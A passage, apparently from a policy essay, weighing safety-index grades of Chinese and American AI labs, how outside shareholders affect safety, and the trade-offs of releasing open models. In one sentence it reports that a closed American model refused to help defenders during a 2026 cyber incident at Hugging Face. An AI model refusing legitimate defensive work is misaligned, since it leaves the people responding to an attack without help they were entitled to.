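DeepSeek got the same grade as Zhipu, which was then about to go public, and a slightly better grade than Alibaba, which has had public shareholders for years. Outside shareholders had not obviously made the Chinese labs more careful. Meta and xAI, the American companies with the same grade as DeepSeek, both had a dominant founder, but these are too few companies to establish a pattern.

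The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that runs tests without publishing them will score badly. The grades are a year old and predate DeepSeek's outside investment, its V4 models and the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax, so they cannot show whether new shareholders changed anything.

Openness has some safety benefits that such grades can miss. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, a closed American model refused to help with the defence. The defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead, as Kristy Loke writes in Graylin and colleagues' collection. But attackers can download the same model. Once a lab publishes it, neither the lab's shareholders nor its government can limit it to defenders, so any demand for testing has to come before release.
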